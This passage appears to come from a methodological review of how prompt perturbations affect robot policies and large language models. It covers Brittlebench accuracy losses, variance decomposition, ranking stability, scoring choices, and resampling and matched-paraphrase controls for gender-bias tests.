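Stable performance can also mean that a robot ignores its instructions. Watts and Cui cite LIBERO-PRO, an earlier benchmark on which neither paraphrased nor nonsensical instructions hurt performance, because the robots repeated memorised movements. In their own tests on π0.5, convoluted phrasing cut success from 97% to 47% on tasks from its fine-tuning data and made no measurable difference on other tasks. A robustness test for robots therefore also needs instructions that should change what the robot does, as a counterpart to contrast sets.

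Many newer robot models are still sensitive to how instructions are phrased. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) compares success under three styles of instruction. For models that learn to turn instructions directly into movements, the median gap between the best and worst styles was 42% of the default success rate, though one model's gap was only 6%. For a system built around general-purpose LLMs, the gap was 2% to 6%. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) reports that training on more varied instructions made a robot less sensitive to rewording, but its figures come from a single seed.

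### Controls used in each study

| Study | Fresh attack on each model | Edits absent from training | Equal amount of added text | Clean performance | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Yoo and Qi | Yes | Yes | For two attacks | Yes | 3 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Heydari and colleagues | No, random edits | No | No | No | 6 |
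| Li, Wang and colleagues | No, fixed edits | Unclear | Unclear | Relative change only | Not stated |
| Watts and Cui | Yes, new phrasings | New phrasings only | No | Yes | 1 existing model |

None of the six studies reports a copy baseline, and none of those that train on attack texts compares them with random edits at the same rate. SSMBA, in Yoo and Qi's experiment, is the closest to a random-edit comparison. On IMDB, it protected the model about as much as training on an unfamiliar attack did.

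## Measuring how perturbed prompts affect large language models

Researchers apply the same edits to LLM benchmark questions as to film reviews, but a prompt has more parts to edit. It usually contains an instruction, a question and answer options in a particular layout.

Romanou and colleagues released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. It sorts edits into four families, illustrated here with constructed examples:

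| Family | Edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Which part of a cell produces energy? |
| Word-level | Typos, dropped stop words, extra spaces, split or merged words | Whcih part of a clel produces energy? |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | """""Which part of a cell produces energy?""""" |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | You are a biology teacher. Which part of a cell produces energy? |
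| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or both | What part of a cell generates energy? |

The main tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, MathQA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the results may not hold for the best current ones.

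To check that the edits were valid, GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest types (typos, dropped stop words, split words, and merged words). It found five that had lost information needed for the answer, so the reported preservation rate is 99.8%. The failures involved phrases such as "greater than", where a small change can break the comparison.

The true rate is probably lower. Three experts labeled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 accepted almost everything, most disagreements were probably edits the experts rejected. If 5% of the altered questions had become unanswerable, a model that scored 79% before and had to guess on those would lose about 2.7 points. Faulty edits could therefore explain part of the losses from word-level edits.

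### How much accuracy the models lose

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six of the eight models lost to each family of edits, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
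| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level edits hurt every model, including the commercial ones. Padding hurt the open-weight models much more than the commercial ones. GPT-5 had an unusually large loss from paraphrases, but the loss varied greatly between benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

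Each figure in the table is the loss from the most harmful edit in its family. Claude lost 6.49 points from random runs of extra spaces, 4.56 from dropped stop words, 4.28 from typos, and only 0.19 from spaces around punctuation. Its average loss over all six word-level edits is 3.2 points, about half the figure in the table.

Taking the worst result also turns random noise into an apparent loss. If six edits have no effect but each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest of the six scores will average 1.3 points below the true accuracy. With three edits the gap is 0.8 points, so a family with more edits tends to look more harmful. Claude's paraphrase results were losses of 0.08 and 0.38 points and a gain of 0.07, which is little evidence of a real effect. The word-level losses are too large to be noise of this size.

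Edits often reduce accuracy more in combination. When Romanou and colleagues applied two edits in succession to MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%. In a separate test with three word-level edits, step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly, reducing Claude's average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The largest losses came on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short programs. Word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because models copied the damaged spelling into their code. One wrote "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which follows the right logic but cannot run. Such errors matter to someone who needs working code, but they are weak evidence that the edits impaired the models' reasoning.

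### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

A model may get a question wrong in every wording or only in some. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the scores. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* its wording. Then

Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

The first term, item variance, measures how much the questions' average scores differ from each other. The second, wording variance, measures how much the scores for a single question vary between wordings, averaged over all the questions. Consider three questions with four wordings each:

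| Question | Scores | Average | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall average is 0.5, so the item variance is (0.5² + 0² + 0.5²)/3 = 0.167. The wording variance is (0 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.083. They add up to 0.25, the variance of all 12 scores, so wording accounts for a third of the variance.

In Brittlebench, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The share was over half on MMLU and GPQA, but lower on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits because they ran each prompt only once, so answers that changed by chance also count as effects of wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures this chance variation directly by sampling several answers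 to the same question.

Wording can account for a large share of the variance in question scores even when the benchmark score barely changes. For example, if one question scores 1, 0, 1, 0 across four wordings and another scores 0, 1, 0, 1, accuracy is 50% for every wording, but wording accounts for all the variance.

This helps to explain a very different figure from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, where prompt wording explains only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU. Messing splits the variance of the average score, in which changes on individual questions largely cancel out. The four prompts also differed only in the text around the questions, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. In simplified form, for *N* questions and *V* prompts,

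variance of the average = *σ*²(question)/*N* + *σ*²(prompt)/*V* + *σ*²(question × prompt)/(*NV*)

The last term covers prompts that help on some questions and hurt on others. Adding questions shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one, so even a small prompt effect can become the main source of error on a large benchmark. Once Messing had included all the available questions, using the remaining model calls for additional prompts roughly halved the error compared with a single prompt.

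### Whether model rankings survive

Romanou and colleagues report that a single edit changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models and counts any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the order most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 between the rankings before and after the edit. Spaces around punctuation changed it least, with a correlation of 0.91.

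Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models and reached a more reassuring conclusion. On MMLU, paraphrasing lowered the scores of 28 models but barely changed the rankings. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is one minus twice the share of model pairs that swap places. Tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than 5% of pairs swapped.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Six models form 15 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 5% chance of swapping order, at least one would swap 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵), not far below Brittlebench's 63%. Lunardi and colleagues' models also ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so most pairs were too far apart to swap. Models with similar scores at the top of a leaderboard are much more likely to swap.

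Models' answers can also change when their rankings stay stable. Lunardi and colleagues tested models on the original wording of each question and five paraphrases. On average, the models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions. Some of the weakest models were among the most consistent. Four of them had identical accuracy on every benchmark, which suggests that they always chose the same option. Among larger models, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79.

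In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared synonym replacement with changes to sentence structure, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. They tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with free-form answers scored out of 50 points.

| Benchmark | Average loss, synonyms | Kendall's tau, synonyms | Average loss, structure | Kendall's tau, structure |
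|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 | 0.98 | 1.64 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.38 | 0.93 | 2.72 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

Rankings were most stable on MMLU, where scores fell most. On SQuAD, 20 of the 23 models originally scored within 11 points of each other, so small losses could change their order.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that LLMs rely more on particular words than on grammatical structure. The MMLU result only weakly supports this, because the synonym edits also changed the answer options, while the structural edit did not. In one question about Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A model that does worse on the edited question may still understand synonyms well, since a student who knew the theory might also hesitate over the new wording. In Brittlebench, paraphrases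 with new vocabulary lowered Claude's score by only 0.08 points.

Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. But the smallest models had little accuracy to lose, and one with 270 million parameters scored 13.3% on the original questions. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

### Three explanations of brittleness

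Romanou and colleagues conclude that brittleness persists in frontier models. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that it fades as models master a task. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of it to the way researchers score answers. The three studies tested different things:

| | Romanou and colleagues | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
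|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 open-weight, 2 commercial | 9 open-weight | 4 open-weight, 3 commercial |
| What varied | The question and text around it | Wording, examples in the prompt, temperature and random noise | The instruction and answer format |
| Main measure | Loss from the worst edit | Share of questions with the same answer in all 24 versions | Variation in accuracy and rankings over 12 prompt templates |

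Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled 100 examples from each of six datasets, from film reviews to graduate-level science. On IMDB reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81% to 94% of the examples. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

Some of this relationship is automatic, because a model that is nearly always right rarely gives conflicting answers. The researchers therefore calculated a chance baseline. A model with an independent 96% chance of being right on each of 24 versions would be right on all of them with probability 0.96²⁴, or about 0.38. Their baselines for IMDB ranged from 33% to 54%, well below the measured consistency.

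However, beating this baseline is not strong evidence of robustness, because the baseline assumes that every review is equally difficult and that errors on different versions of a review are unrelated. If 4% of reviews are too hard for a model in any wording and the rest are easy, the model will be perfectly consistent without any special ability to handle rewording.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also found models with similar accuracy but different robustness. On BoolQ, OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Mastery of a task therefore does not replace a robustness test, even though it predicts robustness well on average. The study did not cover closed models, adversarial attacks or tool-use tasks.

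Hua and colleagues examined how models' answers are scored. A common method for multiple-choice questions takes the option label with the highest probability as the model's answer, regardless of what the model would write. This can fail if the model would naturally begin with "The answer is" or use a different label format. Another method searches the output for an answer in a fixed format and marks anything else wrong. Hua and colleagues instead gave a second LLM the question, the correct answer and the model's full response, and had it judge whether the response was right.

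On ARC's harder questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Probability scoring | LLM judge |
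|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder questions) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The judge made a large difference, but GPQA rankings still varied a lot. With all seven models, the GPQA correlation was 0.90, partly because a wider range of ability makes rankings easier to preserve. Rule-based scoring can also work well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave a correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge.

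People checked 600 answers per benchmark, from 50 questions in each of 12 templates. Across the templates, the answers to a question were all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC questions but only 52% of the GPQA questions. Better scoring therefore removes much of the apparent sensitivity, but many individual answers still change. The study did not alter the questions themselves, so it doesn't show that typos in a question are harmless.

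Brittlebench's results suggest that its scoring method contributes to the accuracy losses it reports. The scoring program accepts an answer only if the model places it between specified markers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included solved examples and had quotation marks at both ends. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the model's outputs probably contained no answer that the program could read.

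Claude's results support this. In the main tests, typos, dropped stop words and extra spaces lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points. In the separate test of step-by-step reasoning, the same three edits lowered its score by 2.8 points when it answered without reasoning. That analysis left out questions with unreadable answers, but it also weighted the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may not explain the whole difference. Some brittleness remains, but Brittlebench's headline figures probably overstate how often an edit makes a frontier model choose the wrong answer.

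An LLM judge can introduce errors. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC with judges from Google and OpenAI, but those judges had the easy task of matching responses to known answers. Messing analysed a safety benchmark in which judges decided whether responses were acceptable. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

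### Differences in tools and test settings

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) is an open-source tool that, like TextFlint, gives researchers a common set of edits. The October 2026 release has 68 edits in 11 families, including look-alike characters, date formats and line breaks. Each call applies one edit, and a seed fixes its random choices, so other researchers can reproduce the altered text exactly. Edits written by an LLM, such as paraphrases, may still differ each time.

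To combine edits, a researcher applies them one after another and has to record the order, because it can change the result. Capitalising each word in "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but removing the space first gives "Helloworld".

Reproducible edits still need checking for meaning. Tran used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether altered texts kept the meaning of the originals, but there were only six originals, all short. The model accepted every padding and layout edit but only 74% of word-level ones. It also made at least one clear mistake when it accepted an LLM-written edit that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

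Tran also reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", left each model's accuracy on ARC almost unchanged, even though about fifty answers changed.

Scores can vary even when the questions stay the same. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that it ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, with different prompts and temperatures, and accuracy ranged from 74% to 80%. That six-point range is about 12 questions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it reran the test with the same settings. A perturbation study that reports a loss of a few points on GPQA-Diamond therefore needs many repeated runs.

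The software around a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. One example is the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Scores for the same open-weight model also differed between the companies hosting it. Some hosts cut off long answers or returned errors, and Epoch AI's test counted these as wrong answers.

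The computers that run the tasks can also affect a result. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system stopped tasks as soon as they exceeded their allotted computing resources. If a researcher tests the original and altered prompts on different hosts or with different resource limits, the comparison will mix the effects of the edits and the set-up.

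## Separating the effect of an edit from rewording and chance

Suppose an LLM gives a different diagnosis after a researcher changes the patient in a medical case from a man to a woman. The model may have responded to the patient's gender, but it may also change its answer after any rewording, or give different answers to the same prompt.

Two controls help separate these explanations. A resampling control repeats the same prompt to show how much the answers vary by chance. A paraphrase control rewords the prompt by a similar amount, without changing its meaning, to show how much they vary after any edit. The invented flip rates below show why a study needs both.

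| Model | Identical prompt | Paraphrase | Gender swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 14% | 15% | Chance accounts for nearly all the changes |
| B | 2% | 14% | 15% | The model is sensitive to wording in general |
| C | 2% | 4% | 15% | The gender swap has an effect of its own |

Models B and C look the same if resampling is the only control, because in both the gender swap changes far more answers than repetition does. Using only a paraphrase control makes A and B look the same, although A's output is unstable and B is sensitive to wording.

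### Asking the identical prompt again

If an LLM answers "yes" with probability *p* and "no" otherwise, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9, even an edit with no effect would therefore have a flip rate of 18%.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation, but LLM services can still return different answers to the same prompt. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, measured what remained by sending 500 cases to Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature 0. The repeats went through a different hosting service from the main experiment, so they may not reflect the noise in that experiment.

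Some measures stay above zero even when an edit has no effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had LLMs play survey respondents and changed one detail of each respondent, such as gender. One effect size was the absolute value of the average shift in the answers divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. Repeated runs showed that chance alone produces a value of about 0.09 with 100 respondents, so a reported effect of 0.1 would be weak evidence that the edit changed the answers.

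In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of repetition and rewording on 150 tasks in which a model must call the right software function with the right arguments. They ran each task ten times at temperature 0, then five times in each of four wordings. They report that results varied 11 to 58 times as much with rewording as with repetition.

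That comparison mixes two scales. The figure for repetition is the standard deviation of the whole 150-task score, while the figure for rewording is the standard deviation of differences on single tasks. Averaging over 150 tasks shrinks a standard deviation about twelvefold. The paper's appendix also gives single-task figures for repetition. Squaring the single-task standard deviations gives the approximate share of results that disagree:

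| Model | Tasks that changed in ten repeats | Disagreement between two repeats | Disagreement between two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 150 | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 150 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 150 | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Rewording the input changed more results than repeating it unchanged for two of the models, but not for Llama 3.3 70B. These tasks don't involve long sequences of actions, where results could vary more.

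Some benchmarks deliberately combine repetition and rewording. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a set of 544 easy text and image prompts that test whether models answer correctly every time, including on slight variations. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) dates the launch to November 24 and reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on every attempt for just over 92% of the question families. When one correct attempt was enough, the top 12 models all scored above 99%.

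This scoring suits users who need reliable answers, but it doesn't show whether chance or wording caused a failure.

### Rewording by the same amount

Yang and colleagues point out that changing a patient's gender in a prompt also means changing words, which may affect the model for reasons unrelated to gender. Paraphrasing estimates the effect of changing words, but that effect depends on how many words change. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on whether patients could manage their condition at home rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%.

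They therefore match each paraphrase to the edit under test:

1. Count the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the edited version, and divide by the original's length.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the result and ask again, up to 50 times, until the share is within 0.5 percentage points of the target.
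4. If no attempt comes that close, use the nearest one that doesn't exceed the target.

In one case, a gender swap changed one of 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changed one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache".

Matching worked for 98% of the gender edits but only 22% of the edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens. Every failed match changed too few tokens, so the edit under test looks more influential than it is.

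A simpler control adds the same irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment," to the start of every prompt. It needs no LLM and leaves the original text intact, but it doesn't change the same amount of text as the edit. For the question about managing at home, the table shows how many more answers changed per 100 cases under each edit than under each of the two controls.

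| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 8B, matched paraphrase | Llama 3.1 70B, fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 70B, matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Colourful language ("really", exclamations) | 26 | 17 | 10 | 2 |

Against the fixed sentence, uncertain language seems to influence both models. Against paraphrases of similar size, the difference disappears.

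### Gender swaps on 919 medical questions

Yang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 on 919 MedQA questions, after removing those for which the patient's gender matters medically. As described in the first section, a gender swap changed 14.9% of answers and paraphrasing changed 14.1%. These rates correspond to about 137 and 130 changed answers, a difference of seven.

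They used a bootstrap test to judge whether seven is more than chance:

1. Draw 919 questions at random from the 919, allowing repeats, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both flip rates on the questions drawn, and subtract the paraphrase rate from the gender-swap rate.
3. Do this 10,000 times.
4. The *p*-value is the share of draws in which the difference is zero or negative.

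The *p*-value was 0.272. This implies that chance typically moves the difference by about 12 questions, so a difference of seven is unremarkable.

Each draw keeps a question's gender-swap and paraphrase results together. Some questions flip easily under any edit, so pairing the results cancels part of that variation. If the two kinds of flips had been unrelated, chance would typically have moved the difference by about 15 questions.

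To capture the shifts in probability that flip rate misses, Yang and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the probabilities that the model gives to each answer before and after an edit. If these are *P* and *Q*, and *M* is their average, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*M*) over the possible answers. With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, JSD is 0.021 but the answer doesn't flip. If it falls from 55% to 45%, the answer flips although JSD is only 0.007.

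Each question has its own JSD for the gender swap and for the paraphrase, so a paired *t*-test can compare them. For question *i*, let Δ*ᵢ* be the gender-swap JSD minus the paraphrase JSD. The test statistic is

*t* = mean(Δ) / (*s*/√*N*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *N* the number of questions. A large positive *t* is evidence that the gender swap changes the model's output more than rewording does.

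| Model | Flip rate, gender | Flip rate, paraphrase | *p* | JSD, gender | JSD, paraphrase | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.285 |
| 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

The paper's abstract gives only the 8B result. The 70B model, also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, changed about 13 more answers after gender swaps than after paraphrasing, and the excess was significant on both tests. However, testing two models makes a false positive more likely, and halving the usual threshold of 0.05 to allow for this would leave only the JSD result significant. The evidence therefore suggests a small gender effect in the larger model, but it is unclear whether the smaller one has any.

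In simulations, JSD detected effects that flip rate usually missed, especially when the model gave nearly every case the same answer. But JSD requires probabilities for a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't suit open-ended text, and commercial models such as Claude don't supply the probabilities.

### MedPerturb and multiple tests

MedPerturb is a 2025 benchmark for testing whether clinical LLMs react to changes in a patient's gender or style of writing. According to Yang and colleagues, MedPerturb reported that such changes influence LLMs more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with matched paraphrases as a control. They used 100 cases and asked whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as laboratory tests.

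Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models make 120 tests, of which five were significant. If no edit had any effect and each test used a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce six significant results on average, so five would not show that any edit had an effect.

However, the researchers had applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 0.05 threshold by 12, the number of tests for each measure and model. At the resulting threshold of 0.0042, chance would produce about 0.5 significant results in 120 tests. All five significant results were for colourful language on the 8B model, and they cover two of the three questions, so they amount to only two findings. Some of the paraphrases changed fewer tokens than the colourful edits did, which may exaggerate both findings.

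Neither gender edit, swapping or removing the patient's gender, had a significant effect on any question.

Yang and colleagues also tried a resampling control on the same data, drawing ten answers to each prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the prompt did. Only two of those 14 effects also exceeded the paraphrase control. Many of the other 12 probably reflect general sensitivity to wording, but the two controls used different measures and tests, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to two.

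### A gender bias that survived

To check that the paraphrase control did not dismiss every effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after paraphrasing. This shows that the method can detect a very large effect, but not that it can detect a small one with a sample of 100 cases.

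In a harder test, the researchers used Bias-in-Bios, a set of professional biographies, and asked Qwen3 32B whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer for about 31 more biographies than paraphrasing did. This difference of 0.7 percentage points was small but statistically significant.

To measure the direction of the bias, they used the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse". They fitted the equation

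change in log-odds = *β* × *d* + error

where *d* is +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. The estimate of *β* was −0.49, so changing a man to a woman made "professor" less likely. A biography with a 50% chance of "professor" would fall to 38%. Few answers flipped because the model was nearly certain about most biographies.

The direction in which answers change can reveal a bias that the size of the changes hides, because a biased model's answers tend to move in one direction, whereas paraphrases move answers both ways.

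The paper also used DiscrimEval, whose prompts request yes/no decisions about people whose age, race and gender vary. On Llama 3.1 70B, changing a white person to a Black person raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. But these tests measured only how much the model's output changed, so they don't rule out a consistent preference for one group.

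### When chance hides sensitivity to wording

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, combined repetition and rewording to test LLMs that judge other models' output. Each judge assessed 880 items, with two wordings of the instruction and two runs of each. For example, one instruction asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and another "Is the following statement accurate?" Their score is

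ΔJSS = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

A negative value means that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does. Averaged over the judges whose verdicts were reasonably stable when repeated, the loss was 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for judging facts, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Merging the five coherence ratings into two reduced the loss to 7.4 points, so much of it came from having five possible answers instead of two.

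Subtracting the disagreement between repeats doesn't fully correct for random variation. The score is the agreement between wordings minus the average agreement between repeats of the same wording. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each verdict under the two wordings, the expected score is −½ times the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over all verdicts. A judge that always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other scores −100 points. If random variation changes this to 70% "yes" for one wording and 30% for the other, repeats agree 58% of the time and the two wordings agree 42% of the time, so the score is −16 points. The judge looks much less sensitive to wording, even though its usual verdict still reverses.

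This happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly:

| Task | How the judge ran | Agreement between repeats | Agreement between wordings | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Directly | 99.8% | 79.2% | −20.6 |
| Coherence | In the agent program | 68.4% | 56.0% | −12.4 |
| Factuality | Directly | 100.0% | 95.6% | −4.4 |
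| Factuality | In the agent program | 91.0% | 90.0% | −1.0 |

The verdicts became less stable in every respect, yet wording appeared to have less effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges whose repeated verdicts agree less than 90% of the time.

### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Any paraphrase control assumes that the paraphrase has the same correct answer as the original. Changing "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense" may suggest slightly worse pain. Paraphrases that change the meaning raise the control's flip rate and can hide a real effect of the edit under test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning.

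People can check whether paraphrases keep the same meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had three annotators rate whether each pair of judging instructions asked for the same evaluation. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the form of their instructions automatically, but had no independent judge confirm that each pair meant the same thing. Some of the sensitivity they measured could therefore be a reasonable response to a different question.

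The right control also depends on the claim. Paraphrases are a suitable control for the claim that gender matters more than ordinary rewording. If the claim is that a model changes its answers when patients write emotionally, a fixed sentence is too small a change, and a heavy paraphrase may alter the style being studied.

### Too few items and too few independent models

A result that isn't significant may mean only that the test was too small. If 10 of the 100 cases in the MedPerturb analysis flip under the gender swap or the paraphrase but not both, the standard error of the difference in flip rates is about 3.2 points. With the corrected threshold, the true difference must then be at least about 11 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test would usually miss a gender effect of 5 points.

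The Bias-in-Bios experiment shows the same problem in a case where the effect is known. For Qwen3 8B, the excess in flip rate was significant on 4,472 biographies (*p* < 0.001) but not on a separate set of 1,724 (*p* = 0.093), while JSD detected the bias in both.

Testing more models adds less evidence when they come from the same company, because such models often share training data and methods. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 25 judges from eight companies, including seven from one company, and tested whether rewording reduced agreement by more than 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important. All four tasks passed this test when the researchers treated the judges as independent, but only coherence and factuality passed when they grouped the judges by company.

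They corrected for the four tests with the Holm method, which is less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. With judges grouped by company, coherence (0.0008) and factuality (0.0076) were significant. Preference (0.0416) was below 0.05 but above its Holm threshold of 0.025, so the procedure stopped there.

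The paper also calculates a minimum detectable effect for each judge and task. This is the true loss that the test would have an 80% chance of finding, and it is about 2.8 times the standard error. The measured effect was smaller than this in 36 of 87 results, which the paper calls uninformative. That label is too broad, because 68 of the 87 results were significant by a separate test, including at least 17 of those 36.

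A minimum detectable effect is most useful for choosing the number of items in advance. On MedQA, detecting a true flip rate 0.8 points higher under the gender swap than under paraphrasing would take roughly 15,000 questions, and only 919 are available. After the experiment, a confidence interval is more informative. For the 8B model, the approximate 95% interval for the difference in flip rate (gender swap minus paraphrasing) is −1.8 to +3.4 points, so a large gender effect is unlikely but a modest one is possible.
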